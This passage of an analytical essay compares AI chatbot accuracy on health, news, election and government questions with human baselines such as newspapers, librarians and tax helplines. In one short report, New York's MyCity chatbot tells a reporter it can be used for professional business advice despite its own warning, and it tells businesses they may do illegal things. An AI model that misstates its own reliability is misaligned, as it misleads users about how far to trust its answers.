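Bean and colleagues found that participants often did not know which details the chatbot needed, even though they had the scenario in front of them. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions. Their replies also mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some participants misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

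A more knowledgeable model would not help much, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person can identify the right condition only by giving the chatbot enough detail, getting the right condition in its reply, and then picking it out from the others it mentions.

| | Gives enough detail | Chatbot includes the right condition | Person picks it out | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 95% | 50% | 33% |
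| Chatbot always includes it | 70% | 100% | 50% | 35% |
| Chatbot asks for missing details | 90% | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| Chatbot also makes its main suggestion clear | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68% |

Removing every error from the chatbot's medical knowledge adds only 2 points. Better questions and a clearer reply add 35.

Other experiments also suggest that people without medical training have trouble judging the replies. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written as if by patients. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, these results are only suggestive, but they are what one would expect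 if detection rates are low.

People with some training get more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The cases differed from those in the Oxford study, so the comparison can't prove that training explains the students' success, but the trial does show that people can use a model's knowledge to make better diagnoses. Training does not protect people when the model is wrong, as the physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT showed.

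#### What the result means for a comparative standard

Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the Oxford trial, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That may be right, but the trial compared chatbots with searching online and using one's own judgement, not with physicians. By that standard, the chatbots failed on identifying the condition. The trial is strong evidence that people were clearly worse at this when they used them. It does not show that chatbots led to worse choices about care, because people chose about equally well with or without them.

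Even the conclusion about people's choices changes if a chatbot keeps someone away from a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about 13% of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. For some of them, the chatbot replaces an appointment, which is much harder to match than a page of search results, though it may persuade others to go.

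The trial's participants were also not ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can include and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to do so. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Chatbots since the trial

All three chatbots in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. Newer models know more medicine, but the old ones already scored 94.9% on these scenarios on their own, so extra knowledge could add little. Any large improvement would have to come from how a chatbot runs the conversation. MAI-DxO's results suggest that AI can choose good questions when it is designed to.

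*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that medical benchmarks skip the hardest stage of a consultation, because someone has already turned the patient's story into a tidy case. Its tests, which used models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, measured whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly when facts are missing, and leaves notes that a clinician could use.

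*CARE-Bench* focuses on advice about how soon to seek care. It criticises replies that combine home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. A fact-checker might find every part of such a reply medically sound, but the reader still can't tell whether to rest or call an ambulance. When a patient has given too little information, *CARE-Bench* suggests that the best reply may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning.

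Tests like these are quicker than a trial and can keep up with new models. But a model can fail even with the right question if the patient misunderstands it, and only an experiment with people will reveal that.

### The answer or the decision

The Swedish respondents set limits for an AI that refers patients itself. A chatbot can only advise people, so their outcomes may be worse than the accuracy of its answers suggests. Suppose a chatbot recognises 95 of 100 emergencies, as the physicians required, and the nurse recognises 84. If people follow the nurse's advice 95% of the time and the chatbot's 80% of the time, about 80 of the nurse's patients get emergency care, compared with 76 of the chatbot's. Fewer people get emergency care with the chatbot, even though it meets the physicians' limit for missed emergencies. It would match the nurse only if people followed its advice at least 88%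 as often as they follow the nurse's (84/95).

For a health chatbot, the comparative standard should apply to the decision a person makes with it. Drug makers don't control whether patients take their pills, yet trials of medicines usually count everyone who was assigned the drug. The trial with medical students analysed its participants in the same way. Chatbot companies don't control what users leave out or ignore, but they do control much of what went wrong in Oxford. They can make a chatbot ask for missing details, shorten its replies and put the most urgent advice first. They can also choose how it expresses doubt, which affected how often people answered medical questions correctly in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

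Chatbots still need a separate, fixed limit on how often they give dangerous answers. A trial with ten scenarios can miss a dangerous reply that appears once in a thousand conversations, and a chatbot that gives terrible advice could pass a trial if most participants ignored it. Trials are also slow, and people were already using newer chatbots by the time the Oxford results appeared. Companies could check every new version against that limit, and run trials less often to find out whether the answers lead to better decisions.

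A trial of decisions also lets researchers apply the comparative standard without knowing what each person would have consulted instead, because people in the control group use whatever they would have used at home. In the Oxford trial, that meant search engines and their own judgement, because the symptoms were imaginary and participants could not see a doctor about them. A trial with real patients, whose control group could also ring a helpline or book an appointment, would include the people for whom a chatbot replaces a doctor.

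## News answers judged by journalists' standards

When researchers asked patients and doctors how many errors they would accept from an AI, each person had to invent a limit. Journalists already have rules on accuracy, sourcing and corrections, and several organisations have used such rules to grade AI answers about news and elections. They graded only the AI, so comparing it with journalists requires a human error rate from another source.

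### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI news answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions drawn from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added local questions. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

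The journalists judged each answer on five criteria. An answer had to be accurate, including its quotations, and its sources had to support its claims. It also had to separate opinion from fact, add no slant of its own to the broadcaster's reporting, and give enough context for a non-expert. On each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, while a harmless slip counted only as "some issues".

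Of the answers to the 30 shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%). The next table compares Gemini with the other three assistants. Most of its figures are calculated from the EBU's counts, and the accuracy row excludes quotations.

| Answers with a significant issue | All four | Gemini | Other three |
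|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 76% | 34% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Context | 14% | 13% | 14% |

Gemini's handling of sources therefore accounts for much of the 45% figure. It often attributed a statement to a broadcaster but linked to a different organisation or to nothing. It did slightly better than the other assistants on plain facts.

Some of the errors were easier to notice than others. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Anyone following the news would have caught both errors. Readers would have had little reason to suspect ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme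 weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer therefore implied a share of 11% instead of 86%.

Results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed repeatedly.

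### Fewer errors and fewer refusals

The BBC had run a similar audit on its own six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers the BBC graded as having a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is too large to be chance, but the fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, might be, because the BBC graded only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, but it used free versions, while the first had used paid versions of three of the four assistants. The companies have since replaced the models used in both rounds, so these rates are a poor guide to today's assistants.

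The broadcasters also objected to the assistants' confidence. The four assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that an assistant had filled a gap with explanation when a good reporter would have made clear what was not known.

Gemini gave a worse kind of overconfident answer when a Portuguese broadcaster asked it why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. It called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user had got it from science fiction or misinformation. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The answer could persuade someone who knew this to give up a true belief, whereas most wrong answers mislead people who don't know the facts.

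Users would struggle to catch the subtler errors. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the links did not lead to the evidence.

Two features of the audit limit its use as a standard. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they were grading how those assistants treated their own work. The results also varied by broadcaster, from significant issues in 26% of answers at one to 67% at another, a much wider range than chance would produce with about 120 answers each. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but some journalists may also have graded more strictly, despite shared training and examples. If a regulator set a limit of, say, 40%, it could not tell whether an assistant that exceeded the limit had performed badly or been graded strictly.

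### The same standards as people in public life

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots repeatedly instead of once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which produced about 1,540 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

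Full Fact scores answers on factuality, transparency about sources and doubts, timeliness, consistency, and what it calls civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers changed materially over time. A person who got the wrong answer would have had no reason to ask again later, and an audit that asked each question once could have recorded either the wrong answer or the right one.

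Full Fact says it aims to hold machines to "the same high standards we expect from people in public life", but it tested no politicians, so it judged the chatbots against an absolute standard rather than a comparative one. Its past verdicts on politicians can't supply an error rate for comparison, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look doubtful. The five criteria may also demand more of chatbots than anyone demands of people, since few ministers would give the same balanced, sourced and up-to-date answer on seventy consecutive days.

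### Election answers

A small error in an answer about voting can keep someone from voting. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in June 2026. They asked each model 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and five contained a false or misleading claim.

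On the ordinary questions in English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89%. Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English. The models did much better on the false claims, which none endorsed more than 4% of the time.

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the 12% of English answers with outdated or inaccurate information could have seriously misled a voter. The figure seems higher by their own definitions, because they classed another 16% as ambiguous or incomplete, a category for answers that could lead a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. But they chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the rate for the whole country is probably lower.

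The study can't show whether voters would have done better without a chatbot. The researchers built their answer key mainly from official election websites, so those websites would have scored close to 100%. But a voter who searches one may open the wrong page, misread it or give up.

Other audits from the same election year produced very different figures. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an evaluation in which experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on news and consumer subjects. Forum AI found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds that only about 36% contained a factual error. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, describes a Dewey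 Square Group study of chatbot answers about how to vote. In October, 13.9% of those answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter.

### How often newspapers are wrong

The best-known human baseline for accuracy comes from newspapers. In 2002 and 2003, Scott Maier and Philip Meyer sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to the stories' sources and asked them to mark any errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 3,287 replied and found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. Misquotations were the most common error, in 21% of stories, followed by wrong headlines and wrong numbers. If subjective faults such as missing context also count, the share of stories with errors rises to 61%, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

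These results were not unusual. Eight American audits since 1936 found errors in 41% to 61% of stories, according to a table that Stray reproduces from Maier's 2005 paper. When Porlezza and colleagues repeated the method in 2008, sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italian sources replied. In a 2009 Irish study, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 without an error.

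The table shows how much each rate depends on what the graders counted, so comparing Maier's 61% with the EBU's 45% doesn't establish that AI is already more accurate than newspapers. The EBU's 48% is calculated from its counts of "some" and significant accuracy issues, excluding quotations.

| Audit | Any fault | Any factual error | Factual error that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper stories (Porlezza and colleagues; Porlezza and Russ-Mohl) | 61% | 48% | – |
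| AI news answers (EBU) | 81% | 48% | 20% |
| AI election answers (Bloomberg Government) | 90% | 36% | – |
| AI voting answers, English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% | 12% | 12% |
| AI voting answers (Bot Mutiny) | – | 14% | 6% |

The EBU's 45% figure for AI assistants covers only significant issues, while Maier's 61% for newspapers includes misspelled names. If any factual error counts, however small, the rate is 48% for both. The two audits differ in other ways too, so this match is a coincidence and doesn't show that newspapers and AI assistants are equally accurate.

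Maier's graders were people in the stories, so they could check details such as their own age and job title but not the rest of the article. Some may have marked unwelcome facts as errors. Porlezza and colleagues cite earlier research which found that sources and reporters often disagreed about what was an error, and that sources were more lenient towards reporters they knew.

The share of texts with an error also depends on their length. Suppose that newspaper stories contain 40 facts each and AI answers contain 10, and that 48% of each kind have at least one error. If errors fall at random, about 1.6% of the newspaper's facts are wrong, compared with 6.3% of the AI's, so the AI is wrong about four times as often per fact.

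Reporters also have a harder job, because they have to find things out. An assistant that answers a news question mostly repeats what reporters have published, and it can repeat their mistakes and add its own. If 1.6% of the facts in its sources are wrong and it garbles another 3%, about 4.6% of the facts it passes on will be wrong. It can be more accurate than a newspaper only by comparing several reports or finding later corrections, so even the comparative standard is demanding in news.

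Newspaper readers may not notice many errors either. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 1999 survey in which nearly a quarter of American readers said they saw factual errors in their paper at least once a week. At Maier's rate, someone reading ten stories a day would meet about 34 flawed stories a week, so spotting one error a week would mean catching roughly 3% of them. This is a crude estimate, and only the source could have recognised many of the errors. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people read newspapers critically and accept only AI answers on trust.

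### A fair test

A fair test would give the same questions to AI assistants and to journalists on the same day. The journalists would write answers of similar length, using the same published reports and working to a normal deadline. An editor would put all the answers into one plain format, and graders would mark them by the EBU's five criteria without knowing which a person had written. Each grader would mark both answers to a question, as Nature's reviewers did with Wikipedia and Britannica.

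The graders should not work for the organisations whose reporting the answers use. They should also guess who wrote each answer, because if they usually guess right, the test isn't blind. Newspaper articles seldom link to a page for every claim, so most would fail a sourcing test designed for chatbots. The journalists would have to supply links too, or the researchers would have to report sourcing separately.

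Comparing AI answers with journalists' answers would show whether AI meets a professional standard, but few people have a journalist on hand to answer their questions. To compare AI with the sources it replaces, researchers would also need to include the articles, posts or search results that people would otherwise have read.

The amount of work involved may explain why nobody seems to have compared AI and human answers this way. If 20% of AI answers and 15% of human ones had a significant inaccuracy, researchers would need about 900 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours per answer, the grading alone would take one person about two years.

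Testing what readers learn takes less work than checking the texts they read. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that both groups' knowledge of the topics rose by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. On that evidence, chatbots meet the comparative standard for background knowledge of political issues. But the experiment covered only four issues, and its result may not hold for breaking news, where the broadcasters found many of the errors.

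### Corrections

The EBU concedes that all news organisations make errors of the kind it looked for, but argues that they have robust ways to find, acknowledge and correct them. Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* quotes the American journalists' code of ethics, under which reporters should "admit mistakes and correct them promptly". A chatbot's answer usually appears on one person's screen and leaves no public record to correct.

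In practice, newspapers have corrected few of their mistakes. Maier later looked for corrections to 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors (Newswatch, *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*, 2007). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, no newspaper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles, and 130 sources asked for a correction, but the papers published only four. Most people who find errors never ask for a correction. Solomon (2003), in *Newspaper Errors*, reports that only 1% of 262 sources who found mistakes in one newspaper's stories told the paper.

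The earlier formula for residual error can include corrections. If a later correction reaches a share c of the people who believed an error, then

r = e(1 − d)(1 − c)

Suppose a newspaper corrects 2% of its errors and every misled reader sees the correction, which is a generous assumption. If the newspaper has a 10% error rate, a chatbot that corrects nothing would need a 9.8% error rate to match it, assuming people notice errors in both equally often. Newspapers may correct serious errors more often than misspelled names, and they may have become better at correcting errors since they moved online. But on these figures, the lack of corrections is a reason to demand only a slightly lower error rate from AI.

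The privacy of chatbot conversations justifies a separate duty to correct errors. A published story stays where the people it covers, rival news outlets and readers can find a mistake, even if most never report it. NPR's story about chatbots' voting errors needed a correction because it had named the wrong employer for a man it quoted, and anyone who reads the story now can see the correction. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in a private conversation, the man may never learn of it.

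Unlike newspapers, AI companies often have a record of who received a faulty answer, so they could send those people a correction. If a company discovered that its chatbot had been giving the wrong registration deadline, it could send the right one to everybody who had asked. That would mean searching private conversations, so companies might reserve it for errors that could stop someone from voting, lose them money or harm their health. For lesser errors, they could publish a log of mistakes and let outsiders report new ones.

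Companies would also have to check that the chatbot had stopped making the error. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published fact checks of the images and claims, so publishing the truth was evidently not enough to change the answers. Full Fact could use its daily questions to measure how long a correction takes to reach each chatbot, and a regulator could limit that delay as well as the error rate.

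## GOV.UK Chat: an AI that answers for the government

The audits of news and election answers graded chatbots run by other organisations. A government that builds a chatbot to explain its own rules has to decide for itself how many errors to accept. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the official website GOV.UK, has faced that decision with GOV.UK Chat since 2023. The case is unusual because the GOV.UK pages the chatbot might replace are also the standard for checking its answers.

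For the first trial of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (GDS) connected an OpenAI model to GOV.UK's published pages and invited 1,000 people to ask it questions. Nearly 70% of those who answered a survey found the responses useful. But *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, which GDS published in January 2024, reported that the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK". GDS went back to work on the system, which in a few cases had presented incorrect information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

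This was an absolute standard, although GDS gave no figure for it. Some users in the trial dismissed the risk of errors because the chatbot carried the GOV.UK name, which gave GDS a reason to be strict. Such users will probably notice fewer of the chatbot's errors.

### From official page to answer

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the later version handles a question such as "How can I apply for free childcare?" Before anyone asks, GDS selects guidance pages, removes any that contain personal information and splits the rest into sections. Each section keeps its headings, so a rule that applies only in Scotland stays with the heading that shows this.

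A language model first classifies each request as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. A safety check blocks inappropriate requests. The system then searches for sections with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs, and gives more weight to current and relevant documents. A language model, now Anthropic's Claude, receives the best matches with instructions to write an answer from them alone and to cite the pages it uses. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. A second safety check examines the answer.

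The method prevents only some errors. The search can miss a section that contains an important exception, or the model can leave the exception out of its answer. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the system draws on only 80,000 pages of guidance, out of about 700,000 pages on the whole website. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that these do not include the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority.

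GOV.UK Chat declines questions that official guidance doesn't cover, and it doesn't give advice or look up personal records. If the guidance answers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. If a question is ambiguous, it can ask the user to clarify.

GDS also chose accuracy over speed. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the newest models are more powerful but slower. Test users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Showing the first words while the model writes the rest would shorten the wait, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because they examine the finished answer.

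### What the 90% counts

The Government Digital Service began a pilot on the website in November 2024, and a smaller one in the GOV.UK app followed. Across both pilots, more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics.

Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. In the earlier work, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, the experts came from HMRC, and the team also compared the chatbot's answers with examples written by GOV.UK's content designers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers covered only part of the question, so the share containing a false statement may have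 been below 10%, though GDS does not give that figure.

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get no answer.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) soft-launched GOV.UK Chat in the app on 26 March 2026 and announced it officially on 14 May. GDS did not name a level of accuracy that the chatbot had to reach before launch, either in its March report on the pilots or in its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In March, GDS said that the scores were in line with industry benchmarks and that the chatbot beat widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it did not publish the assistants' scores.

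In 2024, GDS judged the chatbot against what people expect of GOV.UK. By 2026, it was also comparing the chatbot with other chatbots. This resembles the moving standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, under which an AI has to keep up with the best systems of its time. The comparison makes sense for people who would otherwise ask ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the answers now meet the standard they failed in 2024.

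By the official launch, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. If all the questions were within scope, the pilot's rates would mean about 1,300 wrong or incomplete answers in seven weeks.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its chatbot to the public and dealt with the errors afterwards. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. Like GOV.UK Chat, it was supposed to rely on official information, from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

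In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's MyCity chatbot was telling businesses they could do things that are illegal. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A chatbot built on official pages can still contradict them.

The city left the chatbot online, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). It added a more prominent warning that told users to check every answer and not to treat any as professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). One of the mayor's advisers compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes before it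 improved.

The official responsible for small businesses had set a much stricter standard a few weeks earlier. He mentioned an airline that faced a legal claim because its chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds. He said that government could not risk losing trust "even one time", a standard that no chatbot answering thousands of questions could meet.

The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible budget saving of around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website.

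The reporters published examples of errors, which can't show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether business owners would have done better by phoning the city. But the errors concerned basic rules, including the minimum wage, and a private trial like Britain's would probably have exposed them before any business relied on them.

### A tax answer with a misleading first line

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat on common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the results.

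The chatbot gave one good answer. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, it correctly said the threshold for savings income was £10,000 and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

Another answer was wrong. The chatbot said no tax would arise when it was asked whether a person who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 may owe tax on a gain of £100,000, although they received no money.

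The third question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the rule depends on total taxable income, and the threshold is £35,000. The answer is right for a pensioner with no other income, but one who also receives £3,000 in taxable rent has to repay the money. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking whether total income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed this.

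An assessor who reads the whole answer might mark it as accurate because it includes the necessary condition, but a pensioner with rental income who reads only the first sentence would be misled. The earlier formula for residual error would miss this case because it counts only people misled by answers marked wrong. Assessors could catch the problem by marking the first sentence separately. The chatbot could also begin with the condition: "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000."

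LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was lower than 90%, but warned that its sample was small. It advises people to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots. It also reminds them that taxpayers must still follow the rules, even if the chatbot has misled them.

### General chatbots on government questions

People who don't use the GOV.UK app can put the same questions to a general chatbot. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such chatbots answer. The project, led by the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, used an AI model to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions with reference answers. The questions imitate online forum posts and are written as if by people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK. The researchers tested 11 models on up to 7,355 of these questions.

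Software split each model's answer into separate claims, and another AI model checked whether the reference answer supported them. The score combines precision (P), the share of claims that the reference supports, with recall (R), the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1:

F = 2PR/(P + R)

If the reference contains 6 facts and the chatbot makes 8 claims, 6 of them supported, then P is 0.75, R is 1 and the score is 0.86. A true claim lowers the score if it isn't in the reference. But R can reach 1 even if several supported claims repeat the same fact and the answer leaves out an important one.

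The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and their median scores from 0.86 to 0.96. The averages are lower because a minority of answers were very bad. In one example from the Open Data Institute, a model said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead someone to spend money and worry needlessly. Another model told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

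These scores can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, which is a share of whole answers. They may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.87, even though it made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters long. To score that high, at least 77% of its claims must have been counted as supported by the reference answers. Some of the claims were repetitive, but the small model that checked them may also have accepted some unsupported ones. Human reviewers did mostly agree with that model's verdicts on a sample.

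The difference in refusals is clearer. Without examples to follow, none of the general models declined more than 1.4% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Majithia and colleagues tested the models without web search, so current chatbots that look up GOV.UK pages should do better.

Searching the web does not entirely solve the problem. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) gives an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone asked Google how much it costs to set up a charity, and an AI-written summary gave the cost as £40 by post or £13 online. According to the department, the current fees for incorporating a company were £124 and £100. The correct figures were on GOV.UK, but few people open a page after reading a summary.

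### How often librarians and helplines are right

Before websites, people took questions about government to a library or a helpline, and researchers have tested both by posing as members of the public. In a 1986 study, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure sent graduate students to ask 390 factual questions at 26 American libraries that held government publications. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reports that the librarians answered 241 correctly, or 62%. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 62% of answers were correct, and Hernon and McClure summed up the results as the "55 percent rule".

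Librarians objected that such questions were harder than most they deal with. Routine questions would have raised the score considerably, and different staff received different questions. The results are still useful because questions about government documents resemble what people ask GOV.UK Chat. The librarian gave wrong information in 64% of the failures, and in most of the others said they didn't know or that the library had no suitable source.

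Tax helplines did about as well. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 1,908 test calls to the federal tax agency, the IRS, in 1988 and got correct answers 64% of the time. The IRS's own test of 14,876 calls the following year found 62.8% of answers correct, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990). GAO staff independently scored a sample of those calls and found 67.2% correct.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about incomplete answers like the one GOV.UK Chat gave on winter fuel. In GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989), the auditors objected that many answers the IRS wanted to score as correct were incomplete and potentially misleading. In 1988, IRS staff had struggled most with recent changes in the law and with questions that required them to ask about the caller's circumstances. The pensioner's question was of the second kind, and a good adviser would have asked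 about other income before answering.

In a more recent test, for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's helplines in early 2025 and asked general questions. Agents answered accurately 54% of the time on business taxes, 56% on benefits and only 17% on individual taxes. Their answers were complete 31%, 33% and 17% of the time, respectively.

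The agency had been reporting accuracy of over 87%. Lenient marking explains only a little of the gap. In a sample of calls about individual tax, the agency rated 87% accurate and complete, while the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. The choice of questions seems to matter more. Most callers ask about their own account, and in recorded calls about individual tax, agents correctly answered 93% of questions about callers' own accounts but only 50% of general ones. GOV.UK Chat's figure for tax could likewise be much lower than its 90% across all topics, as LITRG suspected.

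The Canadian auditors also put six tax questions to AI systems. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, got two right, and publicly available AI tools got five. With only six questions, a score of five is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The agency accepted the audit's findings. The Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) says the agency was working on its agents' accuracy while expanding its generative AI chatbot from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000.

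### Which source GOV.UK Chat replaces

The next table compares these results. The figures for GOV.UK Chat and for librarians' wrong and missing answers are calculated from published rates.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong or incomplete | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK page, found and understood | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GOV.UK Chat, questions within scope | 79 | 9 | 12 |
| US librarians, 1986 | 62 | 24 | 13 |
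| US tax helpline, 1988 | 64 | 36 | – |

Assessors use the official page to decide what counts as an error, so the page is correct by definition and the chatbot cannot be more accurate. For people who would have found, read and understood the page, the chatbot's only benefit is saving time, and it gives 9 in 100 of them a worse answer.

But some people never find the page, and others misread it. GDS hasn't published how many. When readers of its 2024 report asked how the chatbot compared with searching or browsing the site, GDS replied that it hadn't compared them directly because its existing measures were unsuitable. Suppose 100 people search GOV.UK, and 70 find the right answer, 5 misunderstand the page and 25 give up. The chatbot would produce 9 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, if nobody noticed its errors. It would be worth having as long as a wrong answer does less than 2.25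 (9/4) times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true for a question about an office's opening hours, but not for one about a tax bill with a penalty attached.

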